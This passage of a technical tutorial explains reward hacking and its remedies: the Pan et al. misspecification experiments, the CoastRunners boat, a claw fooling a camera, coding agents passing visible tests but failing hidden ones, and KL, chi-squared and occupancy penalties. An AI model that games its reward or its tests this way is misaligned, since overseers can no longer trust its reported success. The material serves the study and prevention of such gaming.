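The first rate is a square, so exact gradient steps never lower proxy return. The second is negative whenever the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. At the start of training, they are only 16 degrees apart. Proxy return rises at 0.0195 per unit of training time and true return at 0.0164, mainly because less idling increases both.

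| Training time | Job | Idle | Exploit | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 110 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

Proxy return and true return are already moving in opposite directions by the time proxy return passes 1. When proxy return is exactly 1, idling and the exploit have the same probability, $x$. The job then has no proxy advantage, so its score stops changing, while the exploit's score rises at rate $x$ and the idle score falls at rate $x$. Proxy return therefore rises at rate $2x^2$ and true return falls at rate $x^2$.

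In this run $x$ is about 0.016, so true return falls by only 0.00025 per unit of time, too little to notice on a noisy curve. Between times 50 and 80 both curves look flat, and an engineer could reasonably conclude that the policy has finished learning. But the exploit's score rises faster as its probability grows, and true return falls to zero by about time 100. At a learning rate of 0.1, this is 500 updates after the curves began to look flat.

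A careful choice of proxy can't rule this out in general. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one return while lowering the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. This is because return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and action, so if two rewards have conflicting weights, some shift in the visits raises one return and lowers the other.

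The theorem shows that such a shift exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Useful unhackable pairs exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of policies. Testing is therefore needed to determine whether a particular learner reaches an exploit.

### Nine flawed rewards in four environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the main experiment on flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxies, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on the true reward.

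Their four environments were a traffic simulator, a model of COVID spreading through a city, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. They used PPO for traffic and COVID, SAC for diabetes, and IMPALA for Riverraid. In IMPALA, an actor-critic method, many parallel actors collect data, and the learner reweights it because the actors' policies lag slightly behind its own.

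Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three types:

- **Misweighting** means that the proxy contains the right quantities with the wrong weights. If the designer cares about commute time and about harsh acceleration, which wastes fuel, a proxy with too small a penalty on acceleration is misweighted.
- **Wrong ontology** means that the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. Average speed and average commute time are both ways to express congestion, but a policy can improve one and worsen the other.
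- **Wrong scope** means that the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push its traffic jams onto local streets.

The main variable was the parameter count of the actor and critic networks, which spanned two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment.

| Environment | Type of flaw | Flaw in the proxy | True return fell? | Sudden shift? |
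|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontology | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Penalty on health costs too small | No | No |
| COVID | Ontology | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
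| Atari | Misweighting | Smooth movement underweighted | No | No |
| Atari | Ontology | Penalty on shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontology | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the change came suddenly at some threshold size, and networks above it showed a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

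#### The car that stops merging

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The policy observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed.

Small networks learned to merge the automated car onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

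Average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres a second and cover the next kilometre in 40 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres a second, which raises the average speed from 25 to 28.6 and saves each of those drivers nearly 7 seconds. But if the stopped car waits for ten minutes, the average commute rises from 40 seconds to about 60.

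Training found this exploit only with the larger networks, even though a policy that just brakes is so simple that the small ones could presumably have represented it too. Network size may therefore affect which policies training finds more than which policies the network can represent. If so, a small trial run can miss an exploit that is simple enough to write by hand.

#### The other environments

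In the COVID simulator, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. The larger network tightened the rules earlier and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward also includes political cost, which was high because the rules were tightened before the public could see many people falling ill.

The glucose policy earned its proxy reward by lowering the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks did this better but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, yet the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. This counts as misalignment only because they chose the patient's expected cost as the true reward. Many doctors would prefer the proxy, so anyone who judges a policy by its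 "true reward" has to decide whose preferences that reward represents.

The penalty on shooting in Riverraid was harmless. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, so these agents scored highly on it. No change to the reward's weights would have revealed the bug.

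#### Other ways to make an agent more capable

Network size is only one source of optimisation power, so Pan and colleagues varied three others. On Atari, they trained for longer with a reward that underweighted smooth movement. Proxy and true return both rose at first, but then true return fell. The table lists this underweighting as harmless on Atari, so a test that varied only network size could have missed the failure that appeared in longer training.

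In traffic, rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a smaller number left proxy return about the same and lowered true return. In the COVID simulator, better information from randomly testing a larger share of the population had a similar but weaker effect.

These trends come from a small number of hand-built rewards, and only one algorithm was trained in each environment. All four sudden shifts happened with PPO, but they also all happened in the traffic and COVID simulators, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the task.

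#### Correlation between proxy and true reward

Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward can miss reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes for two versions of each policy, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy return. Most of the correlations were clearly positive, even where reward hacking occurred, though they were lower for the trained policy than for the early one. Among the four cases tested, only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation.

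Correlation is still somewhat informative. Pairs of rewards with very high correlation showed no hacking, and pairs with negative correlation showed the most. But correlation depends on the policy that produces the data. In the three-action example, it falls from +0.61 under the starting policy to −0.32 when proxy return passes 1, although the rewards haven't changed.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) found the same pattern using a sensible base policy for each of several tasks, including traffic, COVID and glucose. The proxy correlated with the true reward under every base policy, but optimising it still led to reward hacking. A usable proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, but measuring that correlation tests only the situations that arise in ordinary behaviour.

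### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known example of reward hacking is older and much less controlled. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

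The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post, told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the targets also gave the boat a burst of speed. He concluded that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour, and that the link between them is hard to see from the reward alone.

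People often cite the boat in discussions of policy gradient methods, but OpenAI's post doesn't name the algorithm that trained it. Neither does OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software that ran the game and mentions reinforcement learning on several racing games. The most likely candidate is A3C, an actor-critic policy gradient method. OpenAI released an A3C agent with the software, and the agent's documentation, OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), includes a racing game among its examples. If the same code trained the boat, the boat found its exploit despite an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. This is only a reasonable guess, so the boat is poor evidence about any particular family of learners.

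A miniature boat race on a 5-by-5 grid provides firmer evidence for PPO. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used PPO on the true return to train ten well-behaved policies for this task. It explains that an agent trained only on the proxy reward discovers the exploit by itself.

DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners to illustrate a mathematical point about shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. A shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is potential-based, meaning that it has the form

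$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is a score for each state, such as distance covered along the course. With no discounting, the rewards around any closed loop cancel exactly, because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Points for targets don't cancel. A target that reappears pays on every lap of the lagoon.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the boat example that a designer has to judge a reward together with its environment. Points for items along a path are a sensible incentive if each item exists once, but agents can exploit them if the items come back. In one StarCraft II benchmark, the designers rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to shields. One type of enemy has shields that regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and then attacked again instead of finishing the enemy off.

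### Testing a reward before the main run

These cases suggest four tests. The first two need no training, and the other two need only short runs if the simulator is fast.

#### List what the reward leaves out

The designer can start by listing everything that would make a person reject the finished controller, then marking which items the reward measures. For a robot arm, the list might include dropped objects, worn gears, noise and collisions with people. It will never be complete. Amodei half-seriously put the number of unstated concerns at 10,000.

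Designers can look for gaps in the reward by checking for each of the three types of flaw. To check for misweighting, they can work out how much of one quantity the agent could trade for another. If the agent gains 1 point for each second saved and loses 0.01 points for each lane change, it breaks even when it makes 100 lane changes to save one second. To check for a wrong ontology, they can look for ways to improve the proxy without improving what it stands for. To check for a wrong scope, they can look at the places, times and people that the reward leaves out, such as the queue on the ramp.

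A separate list for the environment should include anything that respawns, regenerates or resets, any state in which the agent can wait safely while reward accumulates, and any known bug in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels of the dungeon and killed monsters as they appeared. The game's goal is to bring an amulet up from the bottom, but killing monsters was a much easier way to score points.

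#### Write the exploit by hand

For each gap, a designer can write two short scripts, one that exploits it and one that does the task as intended, even if clumsily. The designer then runs both for a few dozen episodes and compares their proxy and true returns. On the merging highway, the first script would brake on the ramp and the second would merge at the first safe gap in traffic.

If the exploit earns more proxy reward than the honest script, the reward needs fixing. If the honest script earns more, the result is less conclusive. A trained exploit may be much better than a handwritten one, so a handwritten exploit that scores almost as high as the honest script is also a warning.

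The comparison has to use the learner's own discount factor. Suppose a boat makes five decisions a second, earns 0.3 points per step by circling, and gets a 400-point bonus for finishing the race. With $\gamma=0.99$, circling forever is worth $0.3/(1-0.99)=30$ points. A finish line one minute away is 300 steps ahead, and $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05, so the bonus is worth only about 20. It would have to exceed about 610 points to make finishing worth more than circling, ignoring any targets on the way. Without discounting, circling earns 300 points over a 1,000-step episode, so the 400-point bonus would wrongly appear large enough to prevent it.

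A penalty is also safer if it brings the exploit's reward below the policy's starting average, rather than just below the reward for the honest behaviour. If a penalty cuts the exploit's reward in the three-action example from 2 to 0.9, the job becomes the best action. But the exploit still earns far more than the starting average, which is now about 0.11, so early training makes it more likely. If the exploit had started out more likely than the job, learning could even stall on it, as Shang and colleagues warn.

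After each fix, the scripts should run again, along with new scripts that test whatever the fix changed. The StarCraft II designers patched the shield exploit, but agents later found a way to break the simulator itself.

#### Train at several sizes

Handwritten scripts find only the exploits that somebody has thought of. Researchers can look for others by training networks of three sizes on the same proxy, each with about ten times as many parameters as the last. They can run several seeds at each size and plot proxy return and true return against size. If proxy return keeps rising with size while true return falls, the reward has a flaw that bigger networks exploit.

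Because the change can be sudden, results from smaller networks may not hold for a slightly larger one, so the largest test network should be bigger than the one planned for the main run. The Atari result is a reason to run at least one network longer than planned, and the traffic result is a reason to repeat the test at the finest control resolution the real system will have.

In a simulator that runs 100,000 steps a second, this sweep takes about two hours for three sizes with five seeds each and 50 million steps a run. The sweep is infeasible on a real robot, so the check there has to rely mostly on the handwritten scripts.

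#### Keep one measure out of the reward

All these tests need a measure of true return that the agent does not train on. If measuring it at every step is impractical, a sample may be enough, such as a person's ratings of 50 episodes.

On the merging highway, the measure used in the check has to include everyone who set out. The obvious choice, the average time of completed trips, leaves out any car that never finishes. In the example with 21 cars, that average falls from 40 seconds to 33 when the ramp car stops, so the check would approve the exploit.

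Watching videos helps, but it can fail. Dharna and colleagues retell an early experiment in which people judged from a single camera whether a robot claw was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues for depth. A second camera or a sensor in the gripper could also have been used to check the grasp.

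A withheld measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used. If an engineer trains 50 policies and keeps the one with the best withheld score, that score will tend to overstate how good the chosen policy is, because it was used to select it. It therefore helps to keep a second measure for the final decision. Pan and colleagues also proposed detecting hacking automatically by comparing a new policy with a trusted one, which is useful when no true measure is available during the run.

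### Whether more capable agents hack more

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grow. Later studies, almost all of them on language models, have found more mixed results.

*SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, found less reward hacking in more capable models. It gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then graded their programs on hidden tests. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The benchmark treats the gap between the two scores as reward hacking, and even the strongest models had some gap. The result also shows the value of a withheld measure, since the models' visible scores barely differed.

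*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found less hacking in larger models. Improving the reward also reduced hacking, and combining it with a larger model reduced hacking the most. However, with the improved reward and clean data, a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked 11.9% of the time.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend in one of its environments. Visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, with a hacking score of 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. This threshold resembles those that Pan and colleagues saw in much smaller networks.

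Pan and colleagues trained every network from scratch on the same flawed reward and changed one thing at a time, whereas a comparison of finished language models mixes the effect of size with those of training data, fine-tuning and prompting. For this reason, the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of scale from hacking rates in different models. It cites one comparison within a model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a tool-use benchmark in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. It treats this difference as suggestive evidence about the effect of training, not size.

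The results may disagree partly because the exploits differ in how much reward they give compared with honest solutions. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes all the visible tests, so cheating can at best match its score, and a more capable model has less need to cheat. On the merging highway, the stopped car gets more proxy reward than any honest merge, so a better optimiser is more likely to settle on that exploit. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results. If it is correct, the most useful number to estimate before training is the difference in proxy return between the best exploit and the best honest policy. The handwritten scripts give a first estimate of this difference.

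## Holding the policy close to a reference policy

The difference in proxy return between the best exploit and the best honest policy also determines how strong a reference penalty has to be. Unlike a limit on single updates, this penalty grows as the policy drifts from a fixed starting point. The idea is that people design or train a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind, so it is most trustworthy close to that behaviour. The penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fine-tune a language model against a reward model trained on people's preferences.

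### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single decision with reference policy $\pi_0$, the learner maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-b\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where the weight $b$ is the reward that one nat of drift costs. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a)=b\log(\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a))+b\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

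$$b\log Z-b\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This policy multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward, so the penalty doesn't forbid anything the reference policy might do.

The table applies this to the earlier example of doing the job, idling or using the exploit, with the starting policy as the reference.

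| Weight $b$ | Job | Idle | Exploit | Drift in nats | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 2.90 | 1.60 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.60 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

A strong penalty prevents the worst outcome but also prevents most of the possible gain. The best penalty weight, about 0.79, gives a true return of only 0.17, while always doing the job would give 1.

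He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the ratio between two probabilities to show where the penalty goes wrong. For the exploit and the job it is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{job})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{exploit})}{\pi_0(\text{job})}\;e^{(r(\text{exploit})-r(\text{job}))/b}$$

The job stays more likely than the exploit only if $b$ exceeds the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of how many times likelier the job was at the start. This threshold is $1/\log 10$, or 0.43. The job becomes more likely than idling only if $b$ is below 0.46, so to meet both conditions $b$ must lie in the narrow range between 0.43 and 0.46.

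The penalty works much better against an exploit that the reference policy almost never uses. If the reference policy uses the exploit one time in a million instead of one in a hundred, a penalty weight of 0.15 gives a true return of 0.97. An engineer can therefore estimate the weight needed before training, using the reward difference from the handwritten scripts and the frequency of each behaviour under the reference policy.

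These figures describe a policy that has finished training. On the same example, plain gradient ascent reached a true return of 0.95 at a drift of about 2.1 nats, before it found the exploit. The policy that maximises the penalised objective at the same drift has a true return of −0.21. It gets the most proxy reward possible for that drift, and the exploit adds a lot of proxy reward for little drift, whereas gradient ascent first reinforces actions that are already fairly common. Even a run with $b=0.3$ passes through policies with a true return above 0.6 before it settles at −0.44. In this example, stopping at the right time gives a higher true return than any choice of $b$, but finding that time requires some measure of true return.

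### How true reward changes with drift in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

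They optimised with PPO, using no reference penalty in most runs, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The drift from best-of-$n$ sampling is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats when choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

Gold reward first rose with drift and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, these curves fitted the data:

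$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{RL}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to zero drift, where its slope is infinite.

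Setting the derivatives to zero shows that gold reward peaks at a drift of $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model because it depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha/\beta$ rises from 3 to 4, the best drift in nats, $d^2$, grows by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, so it would be unsafe to copy a drift limit from one reward model to another.

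Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same drift.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, matching the earlier Gaussian calculation for updates that all point the same way. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation between methods. A policy can move far without affecting either reward, and its behaviour can change a great deal after a small update in a particular direction.

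A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, so overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model.

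#### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve, but runs with a penalty stopped at an earlier point on it. At a given drift, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, but warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

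Newer results disagree. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. Every run used early stopping.

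| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

If the penalty only stopped training early, the last two rows would be about equal. One possible reason for the disagreement is PPO's clipping, which limits each update. Gao and colleagues used PPO and note that this limit also slows drift from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, so more drift was left for the reference penalty to prevent. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

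Early stopping depends on someone measuring true reward during the run. A penalty doesn't need this monitoring, but its weight is a guess about how much the proxy can be trusted, and the penalty can fail if that guess is wrong.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can stay small even when a policy changes drastically on a few of them. Kwa and colleagues based an objection to KL penalties on this in 2024. The objection applies when errors in the proxy have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

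Suppose the reference policy produces an output with a proxy reward of at least $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. A new policy produces such outputs with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its proxy return rises by at least about $\varepsilon x$, and its drift is about

$$\varepsilon\left(\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1/x^2}-1\right)$$

For $x$ equal to one million and $\varepsilon=0.001$, proxy return rises by 1,000 and the drift is only 0.02 nats. True return hardly changes because 99.9% of the policy's outputs stay the same. Larger values of $x$ can make the gain arbitrarily large and the drift arbitrarily small. The formula for the best policy also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every $b$.

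With normally distributed rewards, the same 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Whether a KL limit is safe therefore depends on the tail of the reward distribution. Rewards with a fixed maximum can't have an infinite tail, but if the maximum is far above ordinary rewards, the same trick can still work on a smaller scale.

Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that the proxy's errors aren't just ordinary noise. If the proxy equaled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of any proxy gain would come from selecting outputs whose noise happened to be high, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance. With equal variances, half of each gain would be real. Gold reward would then rise more slowly than proxy reward but would never fall. It did fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or the policy found outputs where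 the proxy was systematically wrong, though the curves don't show which.

### How much drift the preference data support

More preference data make a reward model more accurate, so they should also allow more drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all the answers relevant. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain more than

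$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit set by $K$ comes from how strongly a policy can select among answers while staying within $K$ nats of the reference policy. This produces the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues found at low drift. The limit set by $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so they can't identify an answer better than the best of those. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

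The drift limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. With $p=1$, the data term is 8.7 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. A hundred times as much data allows 4.6 more nats of drift and raises the ceiling on the gain by 24%. These numbers illustrate the trend and are not recommended settings, since nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, more than the alternatives they tried. But they optimised by best-of-$n$ and by reweighting sampled answers, not by policy gradients. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so the logarithmic growth may carry over to it, but the number of nats may not.

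### Penalising visited states instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, questions whether the standard penalty should use KL divergence and whether it should compare action probabilities. The paper defines a proxy as reasonable if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that were never related to the goal, and its threshold is the true reward the designer could have had without any training.

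#### A bound on true reward

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, and let $G$ be the gain in true return in the corresponding units. Then

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{base}(s,a)}-1$$

Here $\mu$ is the occupancy measure of each policy, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is another measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

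The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder can therefore add at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the average proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from an increase in true reward.

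The bound suggests subtracting $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from proxy return, with $\lambda$ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. If a policy makes the right-hand side of the bound positive, its true return must be higher than the reference policy's. For some tasks no policy can do this, even though better policies exist, and the penalty then prevents both reward hacking and improvement.

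In the three-action example, $r$ is 0.61 and $\lambda$ is 0.28. The best policy under this penalty does the job 81% of the time and uses the exploit 19% of the time, for a true return of 0.62. With the KL penalty, no weight gives a true return above 0.17. The example has only one decision, so visited states play no part and the improvement comes entirely from replacing KL with $\chi^2$. Under this policy, the job is 8 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the exploit is 19 times as likely. KL divergence penalizes the logarithms of these ratios, 2.1 and 2.9, which are not very different, while $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes the ratios themselves.

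The same property helps against heavy tails. In the example with a reward of one million, the drift is 0.02 nats, but $\chi^2$ is about a million.

#### Why small changes in actions can lead to very different states

Suppose a delivery robot leaves the path with probability 0.1% at each step and can't get back. Over 100 steps it spends about 5% of its time off the path. A new policy raises the probability to 0.5%, which adds a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats per decision but increases the time off the path to 22%. If the proxy rewards time off the path and the true reward penalizes it, a penalty on changes in action probabilities will barely discourage the new policy. A penalty on changes in the occupancy measure is more sensitive to this shift because it depends directly on how much time the robot spends in each state.

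Laidlaw and colleagues build on a similar example to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee against reward hacking in every task. For any correlation below 1 between the proxy and true rewards, and any fixed way of scaling the penalty, they construct a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the text so far records exactly which tokens the model chose. This may explain why the action penalty has worked reasonably well in RLHF. The two penalties are no longer equivalent when the model uses tools or talks with a person over several turns, because other parts of the environment then also affect what happens next.

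#### Results in five environments

The action penalty is easy to compute from the two policies, but a penalty on occupancy measures has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an extra network, a discriminator, to tell which policy a state-action pair came from. Its output estimates how much more often the new policy visits each pair than the reference policy does. They subtracted a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward and trained the new policy with PPO.

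Three environments were versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks that Pan and colleagues used. In the glucose task, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin, which reversed the roles in Pan and colleagues' version. The fourth environment was RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward. The fifth was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true return of five runs with the best penalty weight.

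| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
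| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the disastrous result in the second row. In the traffic task, the action penalties also closed about 70% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, they never clearly beat the base policy. The one apparent gain, from −12.26 to −12.20 in the pandemic task, is no larger than the variation between seeds.

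The occupancy penalty did better than an action penalty in all four tasks where the two differ. In the tomato task, it scored higher than training on the true reward. In the glucose task, it closed 86% of the gap, while the action penalties closed none of it. Slightly smaller doses of insulin look harmless one at a time, but together they push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, however, preventing reward hacking still left most of the gap open. The penalty in the table closed only 11% of it, and the best variant, a KL penalty on visited states alone, closed 21%.

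The penalty weights were chosen using true return, so these scores show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight. An engineer who can't measure true return has to estimate $r$ and trust the formula for $\lambda$. A rough estimate is less risky with occupancy penalties, which performed well over a wider range of weights than action penalties. The discriminator may also cause problems. In traffic, the KL penalty on visited states had a good median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 between seeds.

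### Dropping the penalty when a rule checks the answer

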